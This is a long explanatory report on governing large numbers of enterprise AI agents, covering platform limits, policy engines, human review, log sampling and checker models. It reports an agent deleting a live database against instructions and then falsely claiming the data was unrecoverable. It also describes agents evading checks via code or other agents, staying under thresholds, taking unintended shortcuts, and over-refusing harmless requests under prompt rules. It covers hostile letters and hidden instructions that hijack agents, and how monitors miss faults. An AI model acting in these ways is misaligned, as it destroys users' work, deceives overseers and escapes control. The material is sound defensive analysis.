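Test cases work for the refund agent because it does one job, but no set of test cases can cover a general assistant that takes on whatever a manager asks. Reid and colleagues argue that this is why many agents never get beyond the experimental stage. Under conventional risk management, an assessor must examine each new activity before it begins, with its full scope written down. A general agent's possible activities can't all be written down, and its behaviour varies from run to run, so the assessor won't approve it. Firms usually respond by restricting the agent until it can be assessed in the conventional way, which rules out many of the uses that made it attractive. Reid and colleagues propose two alternatives but don't claim that either is ready.

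The first is to approve the agent's plans instead of the agent. A manager might ask for a campaign to win back lapsed card customers, and the agent would submit its steps before taking any. This gives the assessor something definite to judge, but it creates many plans to review. If each of the bank's 3,000 agents submitted one plan per working day and each review took three minutes, the work would occupy about 23 people. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and that a model's stated plan may not match its actions. An agent also revises its plan after each result, so the approved plan may be out of date within minutes. Plan approval is therefore most useful for rare tasks with an irreversible step, provided the platform blocks any step outside the plan.

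The second is to treat the agent like an apprentice and widen its authority as evidence builds. The refund agent might begin by drafting payments for a clerk, then make payments of up to £10 on its own, and later up to £50. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that firms require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use. Reid and colleagues object that nobody can punish an AI or hold it answerable. An apprentice who cheats can lose her job, but if the bank protects itself by taking away an agent's permissions, a person still has to answer for what the agent did.

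Showing that an agent's error rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A clean record on £10 payments proves little about £500 payments, because larger payments attract more capable fraudsters. A record built with one language model is also weak evidence about the same agent with a new one, so the agent's authority should drop back a stage until it has built a new record.

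## Limits the platform enforces on every agent

An edit can change how the refund agent interprets a letter, but it can't raise the £50 cap if the refund system enforces that cap and the builder has no access to that system. The platform where staff build and run agents can enforce many limits in the same way. These limits apply to an agent a clerk built this morning and to one she has edited 20 times since its last review.

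Writing and testing such a limit takes about as long for 10,000 agents as for ten. Suppose that staff at the example bank need 100 hours to write and test a rule that stops agents from emailing anyone outside the bank without approval. That is ten hours per agent if the bank has ten agents, and 36 seconds per agent if it has 10,000. Exceptions add work as the number of agents grows. If one agent in 100 needs an exception and each takes an hour to settle, 10,000 agents add another 100 hours. Full reviews, at 20 hours each, would take 200 hours for ten agents and 200,000 for 10,000. The platform also applies the rule every time, so nobody has to remember to check a written policy. Bain, a consultancy, argues that assessment forms and review boards don't scale to hundreds of agents acting thousands of times a day.

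### An identity for each agent

Company systems can apply limits to an agent only if they can identify it, so each agent needs its own identity and credentials, tied to its owner in the registry. If 40 agents share one key, the bank can't cut off one without cutting off all 40. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that attackers can steal keys if firms share them between agents, protect them badly or never change them. If an attacker uses a trusted agent's key, the attacker's actions look legitimate in the logs.

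Staff can't issue these identities by hand. In large firms, the accounts and keys that software uses already outnumber those of people by more than 80 to 1 (Kurtz and Krawiecka, *Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026). So the platform has to create an identity when a builder makes an agent and cancel it when the agent is deleted.

When a clerk gives an agent a task, the platform should record both identities in the log and allow only actions that each is permitted to take. Otherwise the clerk could use the agent to see records she isn't cleared to open, which security specialists call the "confused deputy" problem. An agent that runs on a schedule has no user whose permissions could restrict it, so its own permissions should be narrower.

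The United States has no finished standard for these limits. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at NIST, the US standards agency, to apply existing identity standards to agents and link each one to a specific person. In November, NIST was still inviting comments on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the agency now writes "SI", for superintelligence).

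### Least permission and approved lists

The Directorate's guide illustrates the danger of broad permissions with an invented firm. The firm gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, which lets them change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. With narrower permissions, the same break-in would have done much less damage.

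Booth and colleagues ask how a firm can limit an agent to what it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The bank can start with what the agent should never do. Even if the bank can't predict which records the refund agent will search, it knows the agent never needs to close an account. It can grant too few permissions at first and use the log of refused requests to decide which to add.

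Another answer is just-in-time access, which Kurtz and Krawiecka define as granting a right when a task needs it and withdrawing it when the task ends. When the refund agent opens a dispute, the platform could let it read only that customer's payments for 30 minutes. If a hostile letter tricks the agent into trying to look up other customers, those requests fail. The platform has to check permission at every action, because a decision made once at start-up can become outdated, and an attacker can exploit it.

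The bank also needs a list of approved tools and data sources, and the platform should refuse everything else. This is safer than a list of banned tools, because a new tool stays unavailable until someone has reviewed it. Entries should be narrow, such as "refund a disputed charge" rather than "use the card system", which permits almost anything. The Directorate notes that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so the list should also fix the wording of each tool's description.

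### Caps on money, volume and time

An agent with the right permissions can still do too much of what it is allowed to do. The consultancy Bain recommends hard caps on spending, running time and the number of tools an agent can call in a row. BCG, another consultancy, would attach a budget for language-model use to each agent's registry entry, with alerts and an automatic cut-off.

A cap on volume gives staff time to notice a fault:

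loss = amount per action × actions per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

Suppose the refund agent starts sending a £50 refund to the wrong person every second, and nobody notices for four hours. The bank loses £50 × 3,600 × 4, or £720,000. If the platform allows only 20 refunds an hour, the bank loses £4,000. The agent normally handles about ten disputes an hour, so the cap wouldn't interfere with its usual work.

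Caps on running time stop agents that loop. The Directorate describes a group of agents that keep replanning and passing vague subtasks to one another until they strain the firm's systems. If such a loop makes 30 model calls a minute at 2p each, it costs £36 an hour, or £2,232 from 6pm on Friday to 8am on Monday. A 30-minute cap would limit the cost to £18.

Helpers an agent starts should share the agent's allowance. If each helper gets its own, an agent can raise its cap tenfold by starting ten helpers.

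### Separating those who start an action from those who approve it

Banks commonly have one employee enter a large payment and another release it. The platform can apply the same rule when an agent enters the payment. If a clerk asks the refund agent to prepare a £400 refund for a customer, the platform does not let that clerk or the agent's builder approve it.

An agent makes a poor second approver, particularly if the same person built both agents or both use the same language model. The rule also has to apply to the total of related payments. Otherwise, eight £50 refunds to one customer would avoid the approval that a single £400 payment needs.

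### A stop switch that reaches sub-agents

In further advice in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed ways to interrupt or halt agents among the controls a firm may need. Halting an agent may not be enough, because it may have started helpers that run separately. If a manager stops the refund agent but not its five helpers, refunds may continue. The platform can prevent this by deriving each helper's credentials from its parent's, so that cancelling the parent's credentials also cancels the helpers'.

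Even then, a cancellation takes effect only when a system next checks the credentials. If the refund system checks them once an hour, a stopped agent could keep paying refunds for most of an hour. Systems that move money should therefore check the credentials before every payment.

The example bank needs to be able to stop a single agent, every agent that uses a particular tool or model, or all 3,000 agents. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation that governs every agent in a system can act across all of it without anyone else's agreement. The bank can do this with agents on its own platform. It may be unable to halt an agent on a vendor's servers, but it can refuse that agent's calls.

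Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage. If the refund agent has paid a customer but not yet closed the case, a clerk who takes over may pay the customer again. The platform should list unfinished tasks whenever someone uses the switch. Bain recommends preparing a fallback, such as a simple rule-based process or a person, and calls an untested stop-and-rollback "at best" a hope. A drill might stop 20 agents on a quiet morning, time how long their last actions take to finish, and test whether staff can do the work by hand.

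### A theft that used the victim's own AI tool

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. According to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), the intruders already controlled one employee's computer. Nine days before the theft, they used it and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more engineers' systems.

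Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he describes the other steps, including an over-broad permission to deploy software, as classic ones that needed no AI. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, called the theft "not a single mistake or a single breach", according to Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026). It is therefore unclear how much tighter limits on the AI tool alone would have helped. But an intruder who controls an employee's computer may be able to use any AI tool the employee can, so a bank should set each tool's permissions as if a thief might one day give it instructions.

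The case is also relevant to separation and stop switches. The thieves launched the theft from one engineer's computer with credentials stolen from another, so requiring two identities would not have guaranteed that two people were involved. Approval from a separate device is harder to fake. Binance suspended withdrawals once it noticed the theft, but this didn't stop all the transfers. Its staff had to build new procedures to revoke the thieves' authorisations, which slowed the response, and the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance was trying to stop cryptocurrency transfers rather than AI agents, but a bank that has never practised revoking its agents' permissions could lose time in the same way.

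### Templates with the limits built in

A builder shouldn't have to set up these controls herself. BCG describes templates, which it calls "golden paths", that come with an agent's identity, registration, monitoring and rule enforcement already connected. The builder fills in a form, an automated process creates the agent from the template, and she adds only the business logic. BCG says this cuts weeks of set-up to a day.

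At the example bank, a clerk might choose a template called "answer customers' letters". Her new agent would start with its own identity, a registry entry naming her as owner, read access to the letters sent to her team, full logging and a 30-minute limit on each task. It could save drafts but not send them. She could change its instructions freely, but would have to request any further permission.

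BCG illustrates the approach with an unnamed biopharma company that had hundreds of agents on several platforms, each with its own governance. The company planned a 12-month move to common controls, starting with its most critical platforms, whose teams had resisted central governance the most. BCG gives no figures for incidents before and after. The time saving BCG cites applies mainly to professional developers. A clerk with a low-code tool can build an agent in minutes, so the template has to be at least as easy for her as starting from scratch.

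Templates should refer to limits stored in the platform instead of containing copies of them, so that fixing a faulty limit once fixes it for every agent.

### Rules that take earlier steps into account

Some actions are harmful only because of what the agent did before them. An agent that may read customer records and may also send email could email those records to a stranger, although both steps are within its permissions. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take the earlier steps into account. They use these terms:

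- The execution path, *P*, is the sequence of steps the agent has taken so far in a task. Each step has a type, an input and an output.
- The proposed action, *s\**, is the step the agent is about to take. Its output is still unknown.
- The shared state, Σ, is a record of relevant facts about all the firm's agents, such as which of them have read confidential data.
- A policy function, π, takes the agent's identity *A* together with *P*, *s\** and Σ, and returns a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs must always give the same number, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision.
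- The policy engine is the software that calculates these numbers before each action and then lets it through, pauses it (for example, to ask a person) or blocks it.

Suppose the example bank lets an agent email outsiders unless it has read customer records earlier in the same task. The policy function is

π(*A*, *P*, *s\**, Σ) = 1 if *s\** is an external email and *P* includes reading customer records; otherwise 0

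The same agent then gets different answers in two tasks:

| Step | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a supplier's price list | Reads a customer's record |
| 2 | Drafts an email to the supplier | Drafts an email to the supplier |
| 3 | Asks to send it | Asks to send it |
| Value of π | 0, so the engine sends it | 1, so the engine blocks it |

An ordinary permission doesn't depend on the path, so it would have to allow both emails or forbid both. The engine can keep one marker per task, recording whether the agent has read customer records, and update it after each step instead of rereading the whole path.

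The rule would also stop the refund agent from telling a customer that her money is on its way, because the agent has just read her record. The bank could make an exception for emails to the address on that record. The exception should not apply if the agent has changed the address during the task, because someone could otherwise get the agent to enter a new address and send the details there.

Rules can also return values between 0 and 1. One of the paper's examples divides the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read by the maximum on the scale, so an external email after reading level-3 data on a five-point scale scores 0.6. The engine combines the rules' scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

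*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Ten rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, so the engine might block an action that no single rule would block. The formula also assumes the rules' risks are independent, although several rules may depend on the same fact. Yes-or-no rules avoid both problems, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules to be yes-or-no.

The paper reports no experiments. It shows by argument that a permission which ignores earlier steps can't express a rule that depends on them. It doesn't measure how many real incidents such rules would prevent or how much useful work they would block. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company that is developing an engine of this kind. Its scores indicate how serious a concern is, but nobody has yet calibrated them against actual rule-breaking.

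An agent could get around the email rule by asking a second agent to read the records and send back a summary. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the second agent's markers should at least pass back to the first, but they consider the full design unsolved. The rule would also miss an agent that saves a customer's details to a file on Monday and emails the file in a new task on Tuesday. To catch this, the platform has to mark the file as well as the task.

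### Why an instruction in the prompt is weaker

A builder could write "never email outsiders after reading customer records" in the agent's instructions. This becomes part of the language model's input and makes the forbidden email less likely, but nothing blocks the email if the model produces it anyway.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 in cases designed to provoke rule violations. The agent broke the rules in more than 98% of cases when it hadn't been given them, and in 13% to 15% when they were in its prompt. With the rules in its prompt, it also refused about 9% of harmless requests. A separate model trained to check each action let violations through in about 8% of cases, so neither instructions nor a second model is a firm barrier.

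Instructions do even less when the agent lacks the facts it needs to apply them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gave agents general company rules but withheld details about the people and files involved. Violations fell from 286 of 300 risky cases to 122, which is still about 41% of them. An agent told not to send confidential files to contractors can't comply if it doesn't know who is a contractor. A platform with access to the staff directory can check.

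Bain cites a widely reported 2025 case in which a programming agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a change freeze, despite repeated instructions. The agent then falsely told the developer that the data could not be restored. If the platform had revoked the agent's permission to delete during the freeze, the agent could not have deleted the database even if it ignored the instructions.

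Enforced rules do much better in tests, though partly because of how researchers define success. In *SOCpilot* (2026), language models wrote plans for responding to cyberattacks, and fixed software then checked the plans against written rules. Violations fell almost to zero, and the plans still covered the required tasks. But every violation the study counted was a step that needed approval, which is what the software was built to catch. The result is therefore weak evidence about harms that no rule describes.

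Someone also has to turn written policies into rules that software can apply. *NOMOS* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a language model wrote rules for agents that control physical devices such as robots. About 96% of the actions those rules flagged were real violations, but the rules caught only 71% of all violations. A bank can use a model to draft its rules, but a person should look for violations the rules miss.

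### Agents and harms that the limits miss

The platform can't restrict an agent that runs outside it. BCG proposes putting checks at the company systems as well, so that an unregistered agent is stopped when it tries to call one. The payment system, for example, can reject any caller without a platform identity, but it can't detect an agent operating a signed-in clerk's screen, because the agent's calls arrive under the clerk's identity. Some agents in bought software provide logs but no way to intercept their actions, and Kaptein and colleagues note that a firm can then only detect violations afterwards. An agent that can write and run code might also bypass the checks from inside the platform, for example by writing a program that sends email. The bank should run such code in a sealed environment where the only route to its systems is through the checks, and allow few agents to write and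 run code.

Harm within an agent's permissions is harder to prevent. If the refund agent pays £45 to the wrong customer ten times a day, it breaks no limit. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that a series of authorised steps can add up to a result that nobody approved. An agent might also learn to keep each step below the thresholds, which Kaptein and colleagues leave as an open problem. Platform limits cap the damage while testing and review reduce the error rate, but a bank that relies on the limits alone accepts any losses below the cap.

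Strict rules can also drive staff away from the platform. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarises a report by AWS, which sells agent platforms, based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. The report found that when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and the policy ends up "pushing it underground". This finding supports automatic rules, which give an answer at once. But a clerk whose legitimate email is blocked three times in a morning has much the same reason to find another tool.

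*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that enforced rules can raise the share of tasks an agent completes, because they stop some actions that would silently corrupt records and make the task impossible to finish. Rules can also block useful work, so Kaptein and colleagues recommend running each new rule without enforcing it at first and logging what it would have blocked. Suppose the example bank tests its email rule this way for two weeks and it flags 60 of 2,000 emails. If 54 of the 60 were ordinary replies to customers, the bank should narrow the rule before enforcing it.

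If the policy engine fails, the bank must either stop its agents or let them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping them the only acceptable default where regulation requires the controls. For a bank with 3,000 agents, a software fault could then mean a day of manual work. The bank could reduce the disruption by letting agents that only read harmless data continue, while blocking every payment, deletion and outgoing message until the engine is working again.

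## Monitoring and human review

A £45 refund is within the refund agent's permissions, so the platform's limits won't block it if it's wrong, and a person has to notice the mistake. In the survey by Elsayed and Jones, 40% of the 370 executives rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical, but practitioners said that overseeing every agent and decision is difficult. Human oversight can mean approving each action beforehand, watching the agent live with the power to stop it, or checking a sample of its work afterwards.

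### What each kind of oversight can catch

Only approval beforehand can prevent a harmful action, so it suits irreversible actions. Sure gives the example of a finance agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment but must not send the instruction without the required approval. But an approver sees one request at a time, so she can spot a wrong account number but probably not that the same customer has filed nine similar claims this week. She also never hears of customers the agent wrongly refused, because a refusal produces no payment to approve.

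A supervisor who watches an agent live can catch a sudden change, such as a burst of refunds at 3 a.m., and halt the agent. But she can't reverse payments it has already made. If the agent makes one payment a second and she takes two minutes to react, it makes 120 payments before she stops it. She is also unlikely to notice ten wrong refunds spread over a day.

A specialist who reviews finished cases has time to compare many of them and can include refusals. This is the best way to find faults that develop gradually and are hard to notice, but it finds them only after the harm has happened. Sure also points out that logs can prove what an agent did but not that any control would have stopped a forbidden action. A bank that samples 1% of refunds a month later should not tell its regulator that a person approves its refunds.

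*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation.

### How an approval queue fails

Suppose agents at the example bank send 800 requests a day to three reviewers, each of whom has six hours for the work. Together they have 18 hours, or 81 seconds per request. In that time a reviewer has to open the customer's letter, find the charges and compare them with the proposed refund. If a proper check takes five minutes, the three reviewers can handle 216 requests a day, and the other 584 have to wait. After five days the backlog is 2,920 requests, more than 13 days' work.

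Customers and managers will complain long before that, so the reviewers speed up. According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), when decisions arrive much faster than people can verify them, approval becomes a formality. A reviewer might, for example, approve whatever has passed the automated tests. This doesn't show in the log, because careful and reflexive approvals leave the same record.

Sending more requests to a tired reviewer can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a programming agent. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for 25 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when software sent on only the riskiest 64% of actions. The 42% includes dangerous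 actions that the software let pass without review. Turan assumed the rate of tiring and did not measure it in people, so the figures are only illustrative.

The simulation also suggests that a fraudster could attack a bank by wearing reviewers down with harmless claims before filing a false one. When a malicious action followed 50 harmless ones, it had a 40% chance of approval if the software sent reviewers 88% of routine actions, and no chance if it sent them 26%.

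### How often reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of human reviewers as part of explaining why the company replaced most approval prompts in its programming agent with an automated checker. The company has a stake in the result. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who approved or refused the agent's commands during a coding session. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

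The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than staff at work. But the agent's real users also approve 97% of such prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, which suggests that people review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

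Errors that look like good work are hard to find even for people who are trying. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew the programming language Python six tasks each to complete with an agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

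In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required check, but often in a way that couldn't have revealed the fault. In one task, the code added up a member's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily have exposed this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

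Expertise makes reviewers less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions, but doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study of 27 radiologists. When the supposed AI suggestion was wrong, the share of scans they rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the inexperienced, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

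*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had specialists do tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. A disputes clerk who has to face the angry customer may therefore do better than Anthropic's testers did, but the bank can find out only by testing its own reviewers.

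### Keeping the load within what people can check

Reid and colleagues recommend limiting the number of requests each reviewer handles in a given period, with a limit for each risk tier. When requests exceed the limit, the firm slows the agents down, pauses the least important ones or adds reviewers. At five minutes per request, each reviewer at the example bank could review 72 a day. Any further requests wait until the next day, which delays the business that built the agents but leaves reviewers enough time to check each request properly.

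To reduce the number of requests that people review, Reid and colleagues suggest routing them by reversibility. Automatic rules would handle low-risk actions that the bank can undo. People would review actions that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar, that reach outside the firm, or in which the system has low confidence. For example, an agent could save a draft letter without approval but would need approval to post it. If 600 of the 800 daily requests are minor and reversible, the reviewers have 324 seconds for each of the other 200.

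Reviewers also need authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to a tool, roll back actions that haven't yet taken effect and switch to manual work. If a reviewer can only refuse requests, the same agent may submit the same bad refund a minute later. Reid and colleagues would also have people make some decisions themselves, so that they keep the skills needed to judge an agent's work.

The bank can test whether reviewers are really checking by planting errors in the queue and counting how many they catch. These can be invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, or replays of near misses. For past cases, someone with plenty of time first determines the right answer, which the bank then compares with reviewers' decisions under their normal workload. The platform has to block a planted payment even if a reviewer approves it. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true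 detection rate is probably between 60% and 78%. If they catch 14 of 20, it could be from about 48% to 85%.

Showing reviewers the errors they missed may make them more attentive, though perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

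Warnings about particular cases may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians. One group saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a colour-coded accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. Refusing a request should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

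### Sampling the logs

Most of what 3,000 agents do never reaches an approval queue, so the central team has to check a sample of the logs. The arithmetic is the same as for the refund agent's 300 test disputes: if a share *p* of cases is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one fault, the team needs that chance to be 5% or less:

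*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*)

The team needs a sample of 299 cases for a fault rate of 1% and 2,995 cases for a rate of 0.1%. At five minutes per case, the first sample takes about 25 hours and the second about 250, or two-fifths of the 610 hours the team has to spare each year.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only 40%, close to the rate in the programming study, they need to review 748 cases to be 95% sure of spotting a fault that occurs in 1% of cases. A few clean cases are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent did damage in four of 32 runs of one task. Other tasks had eight clean runs each, which is still consistent with a true damage rate as high as 37%.

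A purely random sample also consists mostly of trivial actions. Suppose a group of agents takes 10,000 actions in a month, of which 200 are payments or changes to customers' records, and ten of those 200 are wrong. A random sample of 299 actions would include about six of the 200 and have only a 26% chance of including any of the ten errors. If the team instead checks 150 of the 200 and 149 of the other actions, it is almost certain to include at least one error. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends oversampling rare but critical categories in this way. It also suggests reading runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

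The team has to correct for this weighting when it estimates the overall fault rate. Suppose it finds seven faults among the 150 risky actions and one among the 149 minor ones. The raw rate is 2.7% (8 divided by 299). But each risky case represents 1.33 actions (200 divided by 150), and each minor case represents about 66 (9,800 divided by 149). The corrected estimate is about 75 faults in 10,000 actions, or 0.75%, with most of them inferred from one case. The correction works only if the team chooses cases at random within each group, with known probabilities. Random selection among the minor actions also finds faults in places nobody thought to check.

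Reviewers who sample from the logs cannot catch actions that were never logged. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that the usual safeguards show nobody altered a log entry, but not that every action was logged. In its experiments, estimates from two logs alone captured the true number of missing actions in only 10 of 277 runs. Counting them reliably required a separate record of the end result. For payments, a bank's ledger is such a record, and the bank can compare it with the agents' logs every night.

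### Using a model to check another model

A second language model can read every log, which no team of people could do. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding human review would have made almost no difference.

Other checkers have done much worse. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared a food-ordering agent's built-in checks with human review of the full transcripts. The checks caught two of nine recurring faults in one batch and none of 23 defects in another. The checking model had often described the problem, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so nearly all the notes about orders and confirmations ended up under "brand voice". The software that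 passed or failed each conversation also did not use the scores. A bank should give its checker a category for every fault that matters and make sure a serious finding stops the agent or reaches a person.

Checkers also struggle to tell real success from a false report of it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), none of five models scored above 0.65 at this on one benchmark. Given one true and one false report, a model with that score would rank them correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

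A checker from the same family as the agent is likely to share its blind spots, because developers train related models on similar data by similar methods. A letter that misleads one may mislead the other, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

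both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), 1% of false claims would get past both. If *ρ* is 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family, 4.2% would. If *ρ* is 0.26, the average for models from different families, 3.3% would.

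In their tests of 15 models, using a checker from a different model family made even less difference. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and mixed pairs accepted 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal signals, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A bank should therefore choose its checker mainly for accuracy. Using a different vendor adds modest protection, as Kim and colleagues' earlier finding about errors shared across companies suggests.

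Adding more checkers doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the nine were worth about two independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People also disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so unanimous models might be right more often on clearer questions.

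Models are especially lenient about what they have just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions either in a new conversation or as a follow-up in the conversation in which the model took the action. The same action often got a better rating in the follow-up. In one setting, a model rating its code in the follow-up was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its own. The bank should therefore run each check in a new conversation.

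Finally, a checker's error rate measured on one agent doesn't generally carry over to another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the rate can depend on the sequences of steps that the checker reads. The team should measure it again after a material change, using planted errors as it does for human reviewers. It also needs people to read a random sample of the cases that the checker passed, because the flagged cases alone won't show which errors it missed.

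### What to report to the board

The board needs a few measures that show whether oversight works, and should know how each can mislead:

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Whether approval is more than a formality | The errors may be too easy, or reviewers may learn to recognise them |
| Requests per reviewer, compared with the set maximum | Whether reviewers have time to check | Staff can meet the limit by labelling risky requests as minor |
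| Time to stop an agent | How quickly the bank can contain a fault | It usually leaves out the time before anyone notices the fault |
| Share of agents with a confirmed owner | Whether somebody will answer for each agent | Owners may confirm without looking, and unregistered agents don't count |
| Fault rate in a random sample of cases | How often agents go wrong | Reviewers miss faults, and an average hides rare but costly ones |

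The last three measures can look good even when the bank is in trouble. If a drill shows that staff can stop an agent in four minutes, but faults run for three hours before anyone notices, the board should hear about the three hours. If 2,850 of the 3,000 registered agents have a confirmed owner, the share is 95%, but if the bank has 4,500 agents in total, the share is at most 63% unless some of the unregistered ones also have owners. A fault rate of 0.75% can also mislead the board if a handful of payments caused most of the losses.

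Measures also become less reliable once people have targets to meet. If the central team must report a detection rate of 90%, it has a reason to plant easier errors. Internal audit could choose the errors instead, and keep a few the same each quarter so that results stay comparable. The board should also decide in advance how the bank will respond to a bad result. It might rule that if reviewers catch fewer than 60% of planted errors two months in a row, the bank will halve the number of requests its agents may submit until the rate recovers.

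## Who answers for an agent

The example bank can tell its board that 95% of its agents have a confirmed owner, but that means little unless the owners know what they must answer for. Suppose the refund agent pays £45 to the wrong customer. Someone who asks who is responsible may want to know any of four things:

- who caused the harm
- who must explain it
- who pays for it
- who can be disciplined for it

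Each question can have a different answer. Say an engineer on the platform team updated the payment search tool on Monday without testing it, and on Tuesday the tool gave the refund agent another customer's record. The update and the payment together caused the loss. The head of card disputes has to explain it to the customer who complained. The bank pays, and its accountants charge the £45 to the cards business. If anyone faces discipline, it is the engineer, or a manager if one told him to skip the test.

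An agent can cause harm but cannot be held responsible for it. If asked why it made a payment, it will give reasons, but these are more output from the same model and may not match what led to the payment. It has no money to pay compensation, and deleting it protects customers without punishing anyone. Reid and colleagues likewise do not attribute intent or moral agency to agents.

### What each candidate controls

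Six parties control part of what the refund agent does:

- The builder writes its instructions, attaches its files and picks its tools from those the platform offers.
- The user decides what to ask it and, when it gives advice, whether to act on that advice.
- The business manager decides whether the agent should exist, what it is for and how much authority to request for it.
- The platform team runs the identities, permissions, logs and stop switch.
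- The central approver, here the agent-risk team, can refuse the agent or attach conditions.
- The vendor supplies the language model and decides when to change it.

One person may fill several of these roles. The clerk who built the refund agent also uses it every day, and if her manager never looks at it, she makes most of the manager's decisions too.

### The argument for a manager in the business

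Most firms choose the business manager. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. A business unit has an agent because it wants what the agent brings, such as quicker refunds.
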